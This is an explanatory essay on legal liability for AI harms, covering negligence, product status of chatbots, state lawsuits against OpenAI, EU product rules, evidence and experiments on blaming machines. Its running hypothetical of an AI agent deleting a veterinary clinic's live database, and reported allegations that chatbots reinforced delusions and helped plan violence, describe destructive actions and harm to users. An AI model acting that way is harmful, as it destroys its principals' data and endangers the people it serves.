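English law has moved slightly towards judging people against machines. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a professional may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. One of its examples is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available AI system could have detected. Another, which Mandagere quotes, is a solicitor in a large commercial case who does not advise the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing documents.

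The idea is older than AI. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from the early 1930s, tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Learned Hand held that a court could find this negligent even though most tugs had no radio, because a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a court in Washington state held that eye doctors could be liable for not giving a glaucoma test, regardless of the custom in their profession.

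English law gives professionals more protection, because they have acted with reasonable care if a reasonable body of the profession would have done the same. As long as a respectable group of radiologists still reads scans without AI, the radiologist in the taskforce's example has a good defence. Under Abbott's standard, the radiologist could be liable as soon as a better system was affordable and available, whatever other radiologists did.

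A&O Shearman objects that if several tools are suitable for a task, the professional should be free to choose among them. The firm expects liability to arise mainly where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. That seems right for the radiologist, whose choice could delay a patient's treatment by months. It is less obvious for the solicitor, whose client might only have paid for some unnecessary hours of reading.

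The taskforce also thinks that a professional who fails to check an AI system's output is likely to be negligent, so using the tool doesn't remove the risk of liability. A radiologist could face a claim for overruling a correct AI result or for accepting a wrong one, and in either case would have to explain a judgement that may have taken a few seconds.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The tests for design defects apply only if AI is a product. The most important US ruling on this so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service.

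American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. They have rejected product liability claims over the content of video games and the written material for Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida court allowed a claim that Lyft's app was defective because it distracted a driver, since that claim concerned how the app worked. In May 2025, the federal court hearing *Garcia* similarly treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving characters human mannerisms, and offering no way to exclude indecent content.

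The court also said it was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the U.S. Constitution might protect. It was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), and no jury decided whether the design was defective. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end.

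The distinction between design and content works for an age check, which the company could add without changing what the chatbot writes. It is much harder to apply to the conversation itself. If a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion, the harmful part is its reply, but it may have replied that way because the developer trained it to be agreeable. A court could reasonably call that either content or design.

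On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) announced separate suits against OpenAI. The states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, Newsroom America, 2026).

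The states rely on consumer protection laws, although these complaints read like a list of design defects. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. This approach lets the states largely avoid the argument about whether ChatGPT is a product and concentrate on what the company knew and told the public. But a victory for the states would not settle whether an injured user can sue over a defective design.

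The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, which goes well beyond correcting a misleading statement. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and that it will work with the states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions Meta's recent $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which shows how expensive such cases can become.

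Florida sued OpenAI first, in June 2026. According to Stan, its complaint describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Texas has also sued, but Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) gives no details of the state's claims.

### Europe's new definition

The European Union has settled the question with a directive that defines "product" to include software, whether it runs on the customer's own device or over the internet. The new rules will apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Information is still not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. Free and open-source software is also exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially. English law has no equivalent, although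 the Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review how product liability applies to pure software, according to A&O Shearman.

The veterinary clinic could not claim under the directive even if it were in the EU, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A pet owner whose own AI agent deleted ten years of family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, though not if a free backup existed. The directive also covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough by itself.

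A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. This test resembles the American consumer expectation test more than the risk-utility test, but it depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on a particular buyer's hopes or fears. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. That would be a problem for Geistfeld's approach, which relies partly on a warning about the remaining risk to protect the manufacturer.

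Courts must also consider a product's ability to go on learning after its release. According to the European Union's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer might therefore be liable in France for an unpredictable failure that could defeat a negligence claim in England.

However, the directive contains a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A developer might argue that its agent's particular failure was undiscoverable. A claimant would reply that everyone in the industry knows that agents sometimes do unexpected and destructive things. Which argument is stronger depends on whether "the defect" means the specific failure or the general tendency. The directive's definition doesn't settle this, so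 courts will have to choose. The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof in some cases.

If the maker of the self-driving fleet releases the $2 million fix as an update in March, that alone does not prove that the cars it sold in January were defective. But while the maker can still update those cars, it cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect was caused by the lack of an update the cars needed to stay safe. A maker that has the fix ready but saves it for next year's model would therefore run a considerable risk of liability.

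## Proving what an AI system did

The veterinary clinic has to prove what happened, so it may lose even if its lawyer has a good argument that the software company was careless. If the engineer had wiped the database by hand, the main evidence would be the engineer's own account, but an AI agent did it, so the clinic has to rely mainly on computer records, most of which the defendants hold.

### Questioning a person and re-running a model

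A lawyer can ask the engineer under oath what was on the screen and why they typed the command. The engineer may lie, may have forgotten, or may be sincerely wrong about the reason, since people do not always know why they made a mistake. But colleagues can contradict the testimony, and a judge or jury can decide whether to believe it.

The agent cannot testify, but its logs may show the engineer's request, the company's standing instructions, the login error and every command in order. That is a better record than most people leave of their work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026), an article on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement, distinguishes cases where nobody kept the records from cases where the records do not reveal how the system reached its output. Better record-keeping would not solve the second problem.

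The taskforce believes these difficulties are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those courts face elsewhere. That is probably right in the clinic's case, because if a confirmation step would have stopped any command to delete live data, it doesn't matter why the agent issued this one. Opacity is a bigger obstacle when the claim is about how a developer trained the model, or when it depends on the system's reason for a decision, as when a hiring tool may have rejected someone because of their age.

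An investigator can also run the model again, which nobody can do with an engineer. Suppose the company had told its agent to finish every task without asking for help, and the clinic blames that instruction. An expert gives the agent the same task 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. The agent deletes the database 30 times with the instruction and 10 times without. If the instruction never prevented a deletion, the share of the 30 deletions that it caused is

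(30 − 10) ÷ 30 = 67%.

That is enough for a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. If the agent had deleted the database 18 times with the instruction, the share would be 8 ÷ 18 = 44%, and the clinic would probably lose on this point even though the instruction had nearly doubled the risk.

The experiment requires the same version of the model, with the same tools, permissions and files. The developer may have retired that version before the trial. English and American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence, but the clinic would still have to pay someone to interpret it. In Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the lawyer David McIlwaine predicts more demand for experts who can explain particular AI systems to judges. He also thinks courts may develop presumptions to help with causation.

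### Three careless firms and one missed tumour

Proof is harder when several firms contributed to the harm. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to score chest scans from 0 to 100 and have a radiologist look at any scan that scores 50 or more. One patient's scan shows a tumour and should have scored 58. But the data supplier had labelled some tumours as harmless, the developer's software blurred small details, and the hospital ran its scanner at a lower resolution than the instructions required. Each fault took 6 points off the score, so the scan scored 40.

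| Faults present | Score | Does a radiologist see the scan? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | Yes |
| Any one | 52 | Yes |
| Any two | 46 | No |
| All three | 40 | No |

The taskforce generally sees no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI, but here the test gives an absurd result. Without the supplier's fault, the scan would have scored 46 and the tool would still have missed the tumour. The tool would also have missed it without the developer's fault alone, or without the hospital's alone. The patient's claim therefore fails against all three, although each was careless.

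English law has an exception for this situation, called material contribution to damage, which the taskforce added to its final statement. According to Mishcon de Reya, it applies when several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant then only has to show that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. Courts already use this approach in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

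The exception would help the patient only with causation. The data supplier may have owed no duty of care to patients it would never meet. Someone would also have to establish that each fault lowered the score by 6 points, which for the mislabelled data could mean retraining the model on corrected labels. If the developer's fault had lowered the score by 12 points and the others by 1 point each, the ordinary test would be enough to hold the developer liable, because the scan would have scored 56 without that fault.

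The patient must also prove that an earlier diagnosis would probably have changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay reduced a man's chance of being cured of cancer from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay.

Mills & Reeve describe a separate exception for cases where the evidence cannot show who caused the harm. It comes from *Fairchild* (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could establish scientifically whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks this approach could also apply to AI. That seems optimistic, because English courts have rarely used it outside asbestos disease. The uncertainty in *Fairchild* also came from the limits of science.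 If nobody can measure the three faults because the hospital has deleted its scans, it would be fairer for the court to draw an inference against the hospital than to relax the test for everyone.

The patient may be able to avoid much of this by suing only the hospital. Because the hospital's duty to patients is non-delegable, it could not escape liability by blaming the tool's developer, though Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* notes that it could then seek a contribution from the developer. The hospital and the developer, which have the most money and the best records, would then have to argue about which of them was responsible for which 6 points.

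### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The traditional American version requires that the accident be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and that the plaintiff did not contribute to it.

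The doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, which gives Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* its title, fits the clinic's case fairly well. Companies that restrict what their agents can delete do not ordinarily lose live databases, and the software company controlled the agent's permissions. The clinic's failure to keep a copy made the loss worse but did not cause the deletion.

The doctrine helps the patient much less. Even a carefully built screening tool misses some tumours, so one miss is poor evidence of carelessness. The miss would be better evidence if the tumour had been so large that any doctor would have seen it. The three firms also shared control of the system, which would traditionally prevent a court from inferring carelessness.

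In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim even though several people had shared control. A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not tell which of the doctors and nurses was responsible, so the court required all of them to explain their conduct. A patient knows as little about what happens inside a scoring tool. But the defendants in *Ybarra* had all taken part in the man's care, while a scoring tool's data supplier may have labelled its images years earlier in another country.

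### What Europe kept and what it dropped

The European Union's new product liability directive deals with the problem more directly. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which is useful when the evidence consists of very long logs. This duty makes the most difference in countries where courts have seldom ordered such disclosure.

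The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The recitals apply the presumption to a product that lacks legally required logging, so a developer cannot benefit from leaving it out. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if that kind of harm is typically consistent with the defect.

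A further presumption applies if technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The developer of the scoring tool might try to do so by showing that the other two faults would have hidden the tumour anyway. The directive does not reduce the developer's liability merely because a third party also contributed to the harm, but it does not define causation, so courts will have to decide whether the developer's argument works.

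The directive does not cover the hospital, because the hospital did not make the tool. The patient would have to prove under national law that the hospital was careless. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to help with such fault-based claims against both providers and users of AI systems. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output, if that was reasonably likely. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

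The withdrawal mostly hurts people whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as job applicants who suspect that a hiring tool discriminated against them. They must rely on whatever help national law gives them. The clinic loses little. An agent that tidies up files would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure power would not have applied to it. The court could have presumed causation only if it found causation excessively difficult to prove, and the clinic would still have had to prove fault.

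### When courts trust the computer

Courts can also make the opposite mistake of believing a machine too readily. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, as Baroness Chakrabarti recounted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly or, in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that "the computer is always right", unless there is evidence to the contrary.

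The presumption helped to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who run local post offices. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls at their branches, and prosecutors, usually the Post Office, accused them of theft, fraud or false accounting. As Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, a defendant without access to the computer system is unlikely to find the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more Horizon data before her trial. She was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021.

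The Ministry of Justice has attributed the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and noted that changing the presumption that computers work correctly would not stop anyone from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made those failures easier because prosecutors did not have to prove that the system worked, which would have required them to look for its faults.

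In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, supporters of an earlier amendment said the presumption also applies in civil law. It could therefore affect lawsuits over AI. Suppose the agent recorded in the software company's log that the engineer had approved the deletion, when the engineer had not. If the court presumes that the log is right, it will blame a person for the machine's error, as happened with Horizon.

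The presumption also suits probabilistic systems poorly, a problem that the research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) raised with the ministry. A screening tool that misses 5% of tumours is working as designed when it misses one. Proof that it was "working properly" is therefore weak evidence that a particular patient was healthy.

The government has moved slowly. Its call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, and in March she proposed letting courts admit challenged computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, the second after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that she would deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. In the March debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot read out the minister's comparison with France, which requires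 proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. According to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, Baroness Kidron called the government's plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would make their case without proper access to the system.

The bill became law in April without either amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence, but the item concerned rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting hearsay. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules. None of these steps removed the presumption.

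### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have been considering a stricter approach. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must check that an expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods before the jury hears it. A party might avoid this check by submitting an AI program's conclusion without calling an expert. If the software company used an AI analysis to blame the clinic's settings for the deletion, the clinic would have no expert to cross-examine.

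Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the standards that would apply to a human witness giving the same opinion. According to papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), a judge might have to consider whether the training data was representative, whether opponents had enough access to the program, and whether anyone had validated it in similar circumstances. Considering access could have helped sub-postmasters challenge the evidence against them.

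The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, objected that "machine-generated evidence" could include a computer printout. This overstates the problem, because a printout of a bank balance does not require an expert opinion. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Judges can already exclude unreliable evidence, but an explicit rule would make it harder for them to overlook the issue.

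In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action while members studied a revised text. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that members planned a small conference on it for the autumn. For now, federal judges must rely on older rules, including one that lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process produces an accurate result.

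## Whether a machine's error is judged more harshly than a person's

The veterinary clinic's lawyer might prove exactly what the AI agent did and still not know how a judge or jury will react. A verdict would not show whether the jurors judged the software more harshly than they would have judged the engineer, because they would never decide the engineer's case. Researchers can test both cases with vignettes.

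In a fair comparison, only the decision-maker changes, while the act, the information available, the loss and the defendant stay the same. If the researchers also assign people at random to the two versions of the case, any difference in the answers comes from either the decision-maker or chance, and chance becomes a less likely explanation as the groups get larger.

McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the user of a driverless car that did identical harm. This is weak evidence about how people judge machines, because it compares two humans, one who was driving and one who was not. When the human was less involved, people shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives, so the lower blame for users does not show that automation makes people more forgiving of everyone involved.

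### A taxi, a pedestrian and a flash of light

The best evidence about judges comes from *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for which Rachlinski and Wistrich gave short written cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. Some of the conferences were compulsory, and the researchers believe that more than 90% of the judges present took part, so the results do not come only from judges interested in technology.

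In the study of fault, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio read about a taxi that hit a woman without braking. She was crossing the street illegally and had glanced at her phone to check that her daughter had got home from school. The taxi had a human driver in one version and drove itself in the other. In both, light reflecting off a mirrored building had made the road look clear to the driver or the sensors. The woman had a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts. Both versions named Yellow Cab as the defendant and stated that self-driving and ordinary cars had similar accident rates.

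The judges divided the fault between the woman and the company. On average, they assigned the company 52% of the fault when software was driving and 43% when a person was. In the software version, 67% of the judges assigned the company at least half of the fault, compared with 51% in the human version.

Nine percentage points may not sound like much, but in all three states a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing. Suppose the woman claimed $10,000 and received exactly the average judgement. If software had hit her, she would get

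$10,000 × 0.52 = $5,200.

If a person had hit her, 57% of the fault would be hers and she would get nothing.

Ten of the 217 judges in the software version gave no usable answer, compared with three of the 314 in the human version. This could distort the result if the missing judges were unusually lenient towards software, but only slightly. Even if all ten had put less than half of the fault on the company, the share of judges putting at least half on it would fall from 67% to 64%.

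The human driver's name also made a difference. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers called the driver Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn to suggest a white man, a white woman or a Black man.

| Driver | Average fault put on the company | Judges who put at least half on it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The judges treated software more harshly than Brad or DeShawn, but the difference between software and Bonnie was small enough to be due to chance. They were also significantly more likely to put at least half of the fault on the company when Bonnie was driving than when Brad was, and this 17-point difference is about as large as the 16-point difference between software and human drivers overall. However, Brad and Bonnie were each assessed by fewer than 90 judges, and the average fault assigned did not differ significantly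 between them. Still, the size of the penalty for being a machine depends on which human driver the software is compared with.

### Larger awards for the same injury

It may be reasonable to expect more care from software than from a taxi driver, and Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that this could justify some of the difference in fault. Their study of damages is a stricter test, because compensation for pain and suffering should not depend on who or what was driving. Another 436 judges read about a 31-year-old programmer hit by a taxi in a crosswalk. Two years later he still had a stiff neck, numbness in one hand and headaches that were sometimes debilitating. The company had accepted full liability, and the parties had settled his medical bills and lost earnings, so the judges only had to decide how much to award for his pain and suffering.

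The average award was $330,000 when software was driving and $256,000 when a person was, a difference of 29%. But the median, the middle award when all are ranked by size, was $100,000 in both groups. A few very large awards can raise the average a lot without changing the median.

The groups differed mainly at the extremes. Nine judges awarded the programmer nothing when software hit him, compared with 21 when a person did. Awards of at least $1 million came from 23 judges in the software version and 15 in the human version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their main analysis, the researchers used the fourth root of each award, which greatly reduces the influence of the largest ones, and still found a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Converted back into dollars, the averages from that analysis are roughly $116,000 for software and $81,000 for a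 person. The effect is therefore probably real, but it would be misleading to say that judges award $74,000 more against software.

It is also small compared with other differences between judges. Canadian judges awarded an average of $118,000, and New York judges $544,000. Politics also seemed to matter. Judges who identified as Republicans awarded an average of $365,000 against software and $172,000 against a person, while Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000. Only 86 judges identified as Republicans, and the researchers tested several characteristics, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose a court.

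Another problem is that 97 of the 436 judges gave no figure, and many of them noted that the case did not contain enough information. The proportion was similar in both versions, so the missing answers do not obviously favour either side. But they suggest that many judges considered the task artificial.

On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers attributed the higher awards to an intuitive animosity towards new technology. This is plausible, but their experiment measured the awards, not the judges' feelings about technology.

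### Car crashes judged by the public

Most other studies ask members of the public how much blame a driver deserves, usually on a scale up to 100. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) tested whether people blame human and automated drivers less in situations that are hard for that kind of driver. A drunk person jumping in front of a car might be harder for a human, who reacts slowly. Crossing the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle might be harder for a machine that has never encountered the problem. Across two studies, 515 people read several stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash.

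People blamed machines more than humans overall, including in complex or unfamiliar situations, but the larger study's result for simple situations was inconclusive. The researchers had expected more sympathy for machines in unfamiliar situations but did not find it.

The type of situation affected blame more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. In the larger study, the average blame per story was about 73 points for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in an unfamiliar one and 47 in a complex one, while blame for machines and humans differed by only a few points. The participants were British people recruited online, and Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that they were not fully representative. Even so, a lawyer defending a driverless car would probably gain more by showing that the crash was hard to avoid than by overcoming jurors' dislike of machines.

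Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020), in *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, also found that 284 people blamed an AI driver more than a human one. Participants assigned more blame when the accident was more severe, but the driver's gender made no significant difference, unlike in the judges' study.

Rachlinski and Wistrich cite the same paper as finding that people praised a driverless car more than a human for rescuing someone, but blamed the two equally for a fatal accident. That result appears to come from a different experiment, reported in *AI, you can drive my car* (Hong, Cruz and Williams, 2021). The two papers share a lead author but have different findings about blame, so a reader who confuses them could attribute one paper's result to the other.

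People sometimes blame a human more than a machine. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues compared blame for driverless cars and human drivers in six kinds of road incident. Driverless cars attracted more blame in five of them. In the sixth, a car passing a stopped bus hit pedestrians who were crossing in front of the bus, and people blamed a human driver much more. An experienced driver knows that passengers often step out from behind a bus, and the participants may not have expected a machine to know this. The clinic's engineer might be in a similar position. Anyone who works in software knows what a live database is, and jurors could be less forgiving of a person who deleted one than of an agent that misread a file name.

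Experiments by Peng Liu and Yong Du come closest to the judges' study of damages. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants thought the victim should receive more compensation when automation caused a crash than when a person did. They also considered the automation-caused crash more severe, whether it injured or killed someone. But a person could take over driving in these semi-automated cars, so participants may have been reacting partly to the relationship between driver and machine. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about driverless taxis.

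### More facts, less difference

The largest of these crash experiments suggests that the harsher judgement of machines may be a first impression. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a crash in which either a self-driving car or a taxi with a human driver collided with another car at a busy junction. After a deliberately vague opening description, people gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the human driver 59.8.

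That difference is statistically reliable because the sample was large, but it is small. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person judging the self-driving car would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 55% of the time.

The investigators then received five more pieces of evidence, on whether the driver or car meant to cause the crash, wanted to cause it, could have foreseen it, was able to prevent it and tried to prevent it. The researchers varied each answer at random. Average blame rose to 72.9 points, and the difference between the self-driving car and the human driver disappeared. Whether the driver or car had tried to prevent the crash was especially important.

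This is encouraging for anyone worried about prejudice against machines in court, since a trial supplies far more facts than the opening description did, but it does not prove that a trial would remove the prejudice. Telling people that a car "wanted" to crash is rather strange, and facts as dramatic as a deliberate collision could mask a small difference that would remain with more ordinary evidence.

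The same experiment found a much larger difference in how people blamed the taxi company, which matters more to a lawsuit. When people rated the company separately, they gave it 68.4 points of blame if its car drove itself and 34.8 if it employed a human driver. By the same random-pairing calculation, a person judging the self-driving car's company would give a higher score than a person judging the human driver's company about 77% of the time. People also blamed the victim slightly more in a crash with a self-driving car, at 26.3 points compared with 20.9.

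These scores do not translate directly into damages. Under vicarious liability, a company normally pays in full for harm caused by its driver's carelessness. If jurors follow that rule, much of the difference between 68.4 and 34.8 would not affect what the company owes. The difference could matter more if the plaintiff has to prove that the company itself was careless, or if jurors are deciding whether to punish it.

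The apparent result of one older experiment depends on which question is considered. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jamy Li and others as evidence that people blame self-driving cars less than human drivers. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite it as evidence of harsher treatment, because people put more responsibility on the manufacturer and the government when a self-driving car was at fault. Both descriptions could be correct, because a person can think the car less blameworthy than a human driver and still want to make its manufacturer pay.

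### Rejected by an algorithm

The differences are much larger in a survey about hiring and benefits decisions. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave two cases to 5,000 people chosen to represent the US population. In one, a well-qualified applicant submitted a résumé and a video interview and did not get the job. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an unemployed person's benefits claim as possible fraud and denied it. Either human staff or an algorithm made the decision.

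| Share who agreed that | Hiring: algorithm | Hiring: people | Benefits: algorithm | Benefits: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process was unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70% | 41.5% |
| It may choose badly or make too many errors | 79.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | 56.1% |
| It was not transparent | 60% | 50.9% | 60.2% | 45.8% |
| It may be biased against certain groups | 55.3% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 44.1% |

The difference in perceived unfairness was largest in the hiring case, where it wasn't clear that anyone had made a mistake, since employers often turn down good candidates. In the benefits case the decision was plainly wrong, yet most people still considered the human process fair. They seem to have accepted that officials sometimes make mistakes, but taken the algorithm's error as a sign that the whole system was bad.

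Everyone read the hiring case before the benefits case, and people who had just read about an algorithm rejecting the applicant judged the benefits algorithm more harshly. Among those who had read about human recruiters, 65.4% called the benefits algorithm unfair and 40.5% said the same of the human officials. This gap of about 25 points is slightly smaller than the gap of about 28 points in the full sample.

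The 42-point difference in the hiring case probably reflects distaste for this use of software as well as a harsher view of machine error. Software that scores a candidate's friendliness from a video is itself controversial, and people might object to it even if it never made a mistake, whereas a recruiter who watches the interview and makes the same judgment is doing something familiar. The benefits case is a better comparison in this respect, because detecting patterns of fraud in application forms is a more ordinary job for a computer.

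Non-Hispanic white respondents also judged the algorithms more harshly, with a difference of 45 points in the hiring case, compared with 37 points among everyone else. The difference was somewhat larger among conservatives than among liberals, which is consistent with the result for Republican judges. The groups most exposed to algorithmic discrimination are not necessarily the most hostile to algorithms, since they have experienced human discrimination too.

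Treyger and colleagues also asked people what they would do if the decision had happened to them. Among those who considered the process unfair, 24.6% were likely to sue over an algorithm's decision in the hiring case and 27.5% over a human's. In the benefits case, the figures were 43.4% and 41.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People were more willing to join a class action against an algorithm's decision than a human's, by about five or six points.

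Those figures understate how much litigation an algorithm might attract, because far more people thought it unfair to begin with. If only people who considered the hiring process unfair would sue, the share of all respondents likely to do so is

0.653 × 0.246 = 16% for the algorithm and 0.234 × 0.275 = 6% for human recruiters.

The same calculation for benefits gives 30% and 17%. Saying in a survey that one would probably sue is much easier than hiring a lawyer, so the real rates would be far lower. But if the proportions held, an employer that replaced its recruiters with software could face more than twice as many claims over the same rejections.

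### Whether familiarity will change the result

Some of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Rachlinski and Wistrich surveyed their Texas judges between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and suggested that the difference might shrink or disappear once driverless cars became common.

Newer findings give that idea some support. The small initial difference in the 2024 collision experiment disappeared as people learned more. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people and found that blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. The cases came from driving, medicine and military decisions, and in each one a human and a machine acted independently. Participants could compare the two directly, which may have encouraged them to judge more consistently than people who see only one version would.

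These studies used different stories from the earlier ones and asked different questions, so they cannot show that attitudes have changed. Giving the taxi cases to a new group of judges would be a better test. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) turns to newer kinds of AI and examines how people see the causal roles of an AI, its user and its developer when someone misuses the system and when the system itself goes wrong. Those situations are closer to the clinic's case than a car crash is, but dividing causation among several parties is different from comparing a machine with a person in the same role.

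Familiarity could also make people harsher, and its effect probably depends on the kind of experience they have. After Liu's team let 300 people ride in a semi-automated car, the passengers had more trust and fewer negative feelings. In the RAND survey, by contrast, people became more sceptical after reading about bad decisions. About 57% of those who had read only about human decisions agreed that AI needed greater oversight, compared with 80% of those who had read about two AI decisions. A juror whose AI assistant has been useful for years may be more patient with the clinic's agent than a juror whose assistant has deleted their files.

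### What a short written case leaves out

Nearly all of these results come from vignettes that take a few minutes to read, while a real trial of the taxi case could last for days. The material the vignettes leave out would differ between a trial over a machine's error and one over a person's, which may make the comparison unfair even though both groups read equally short cases.

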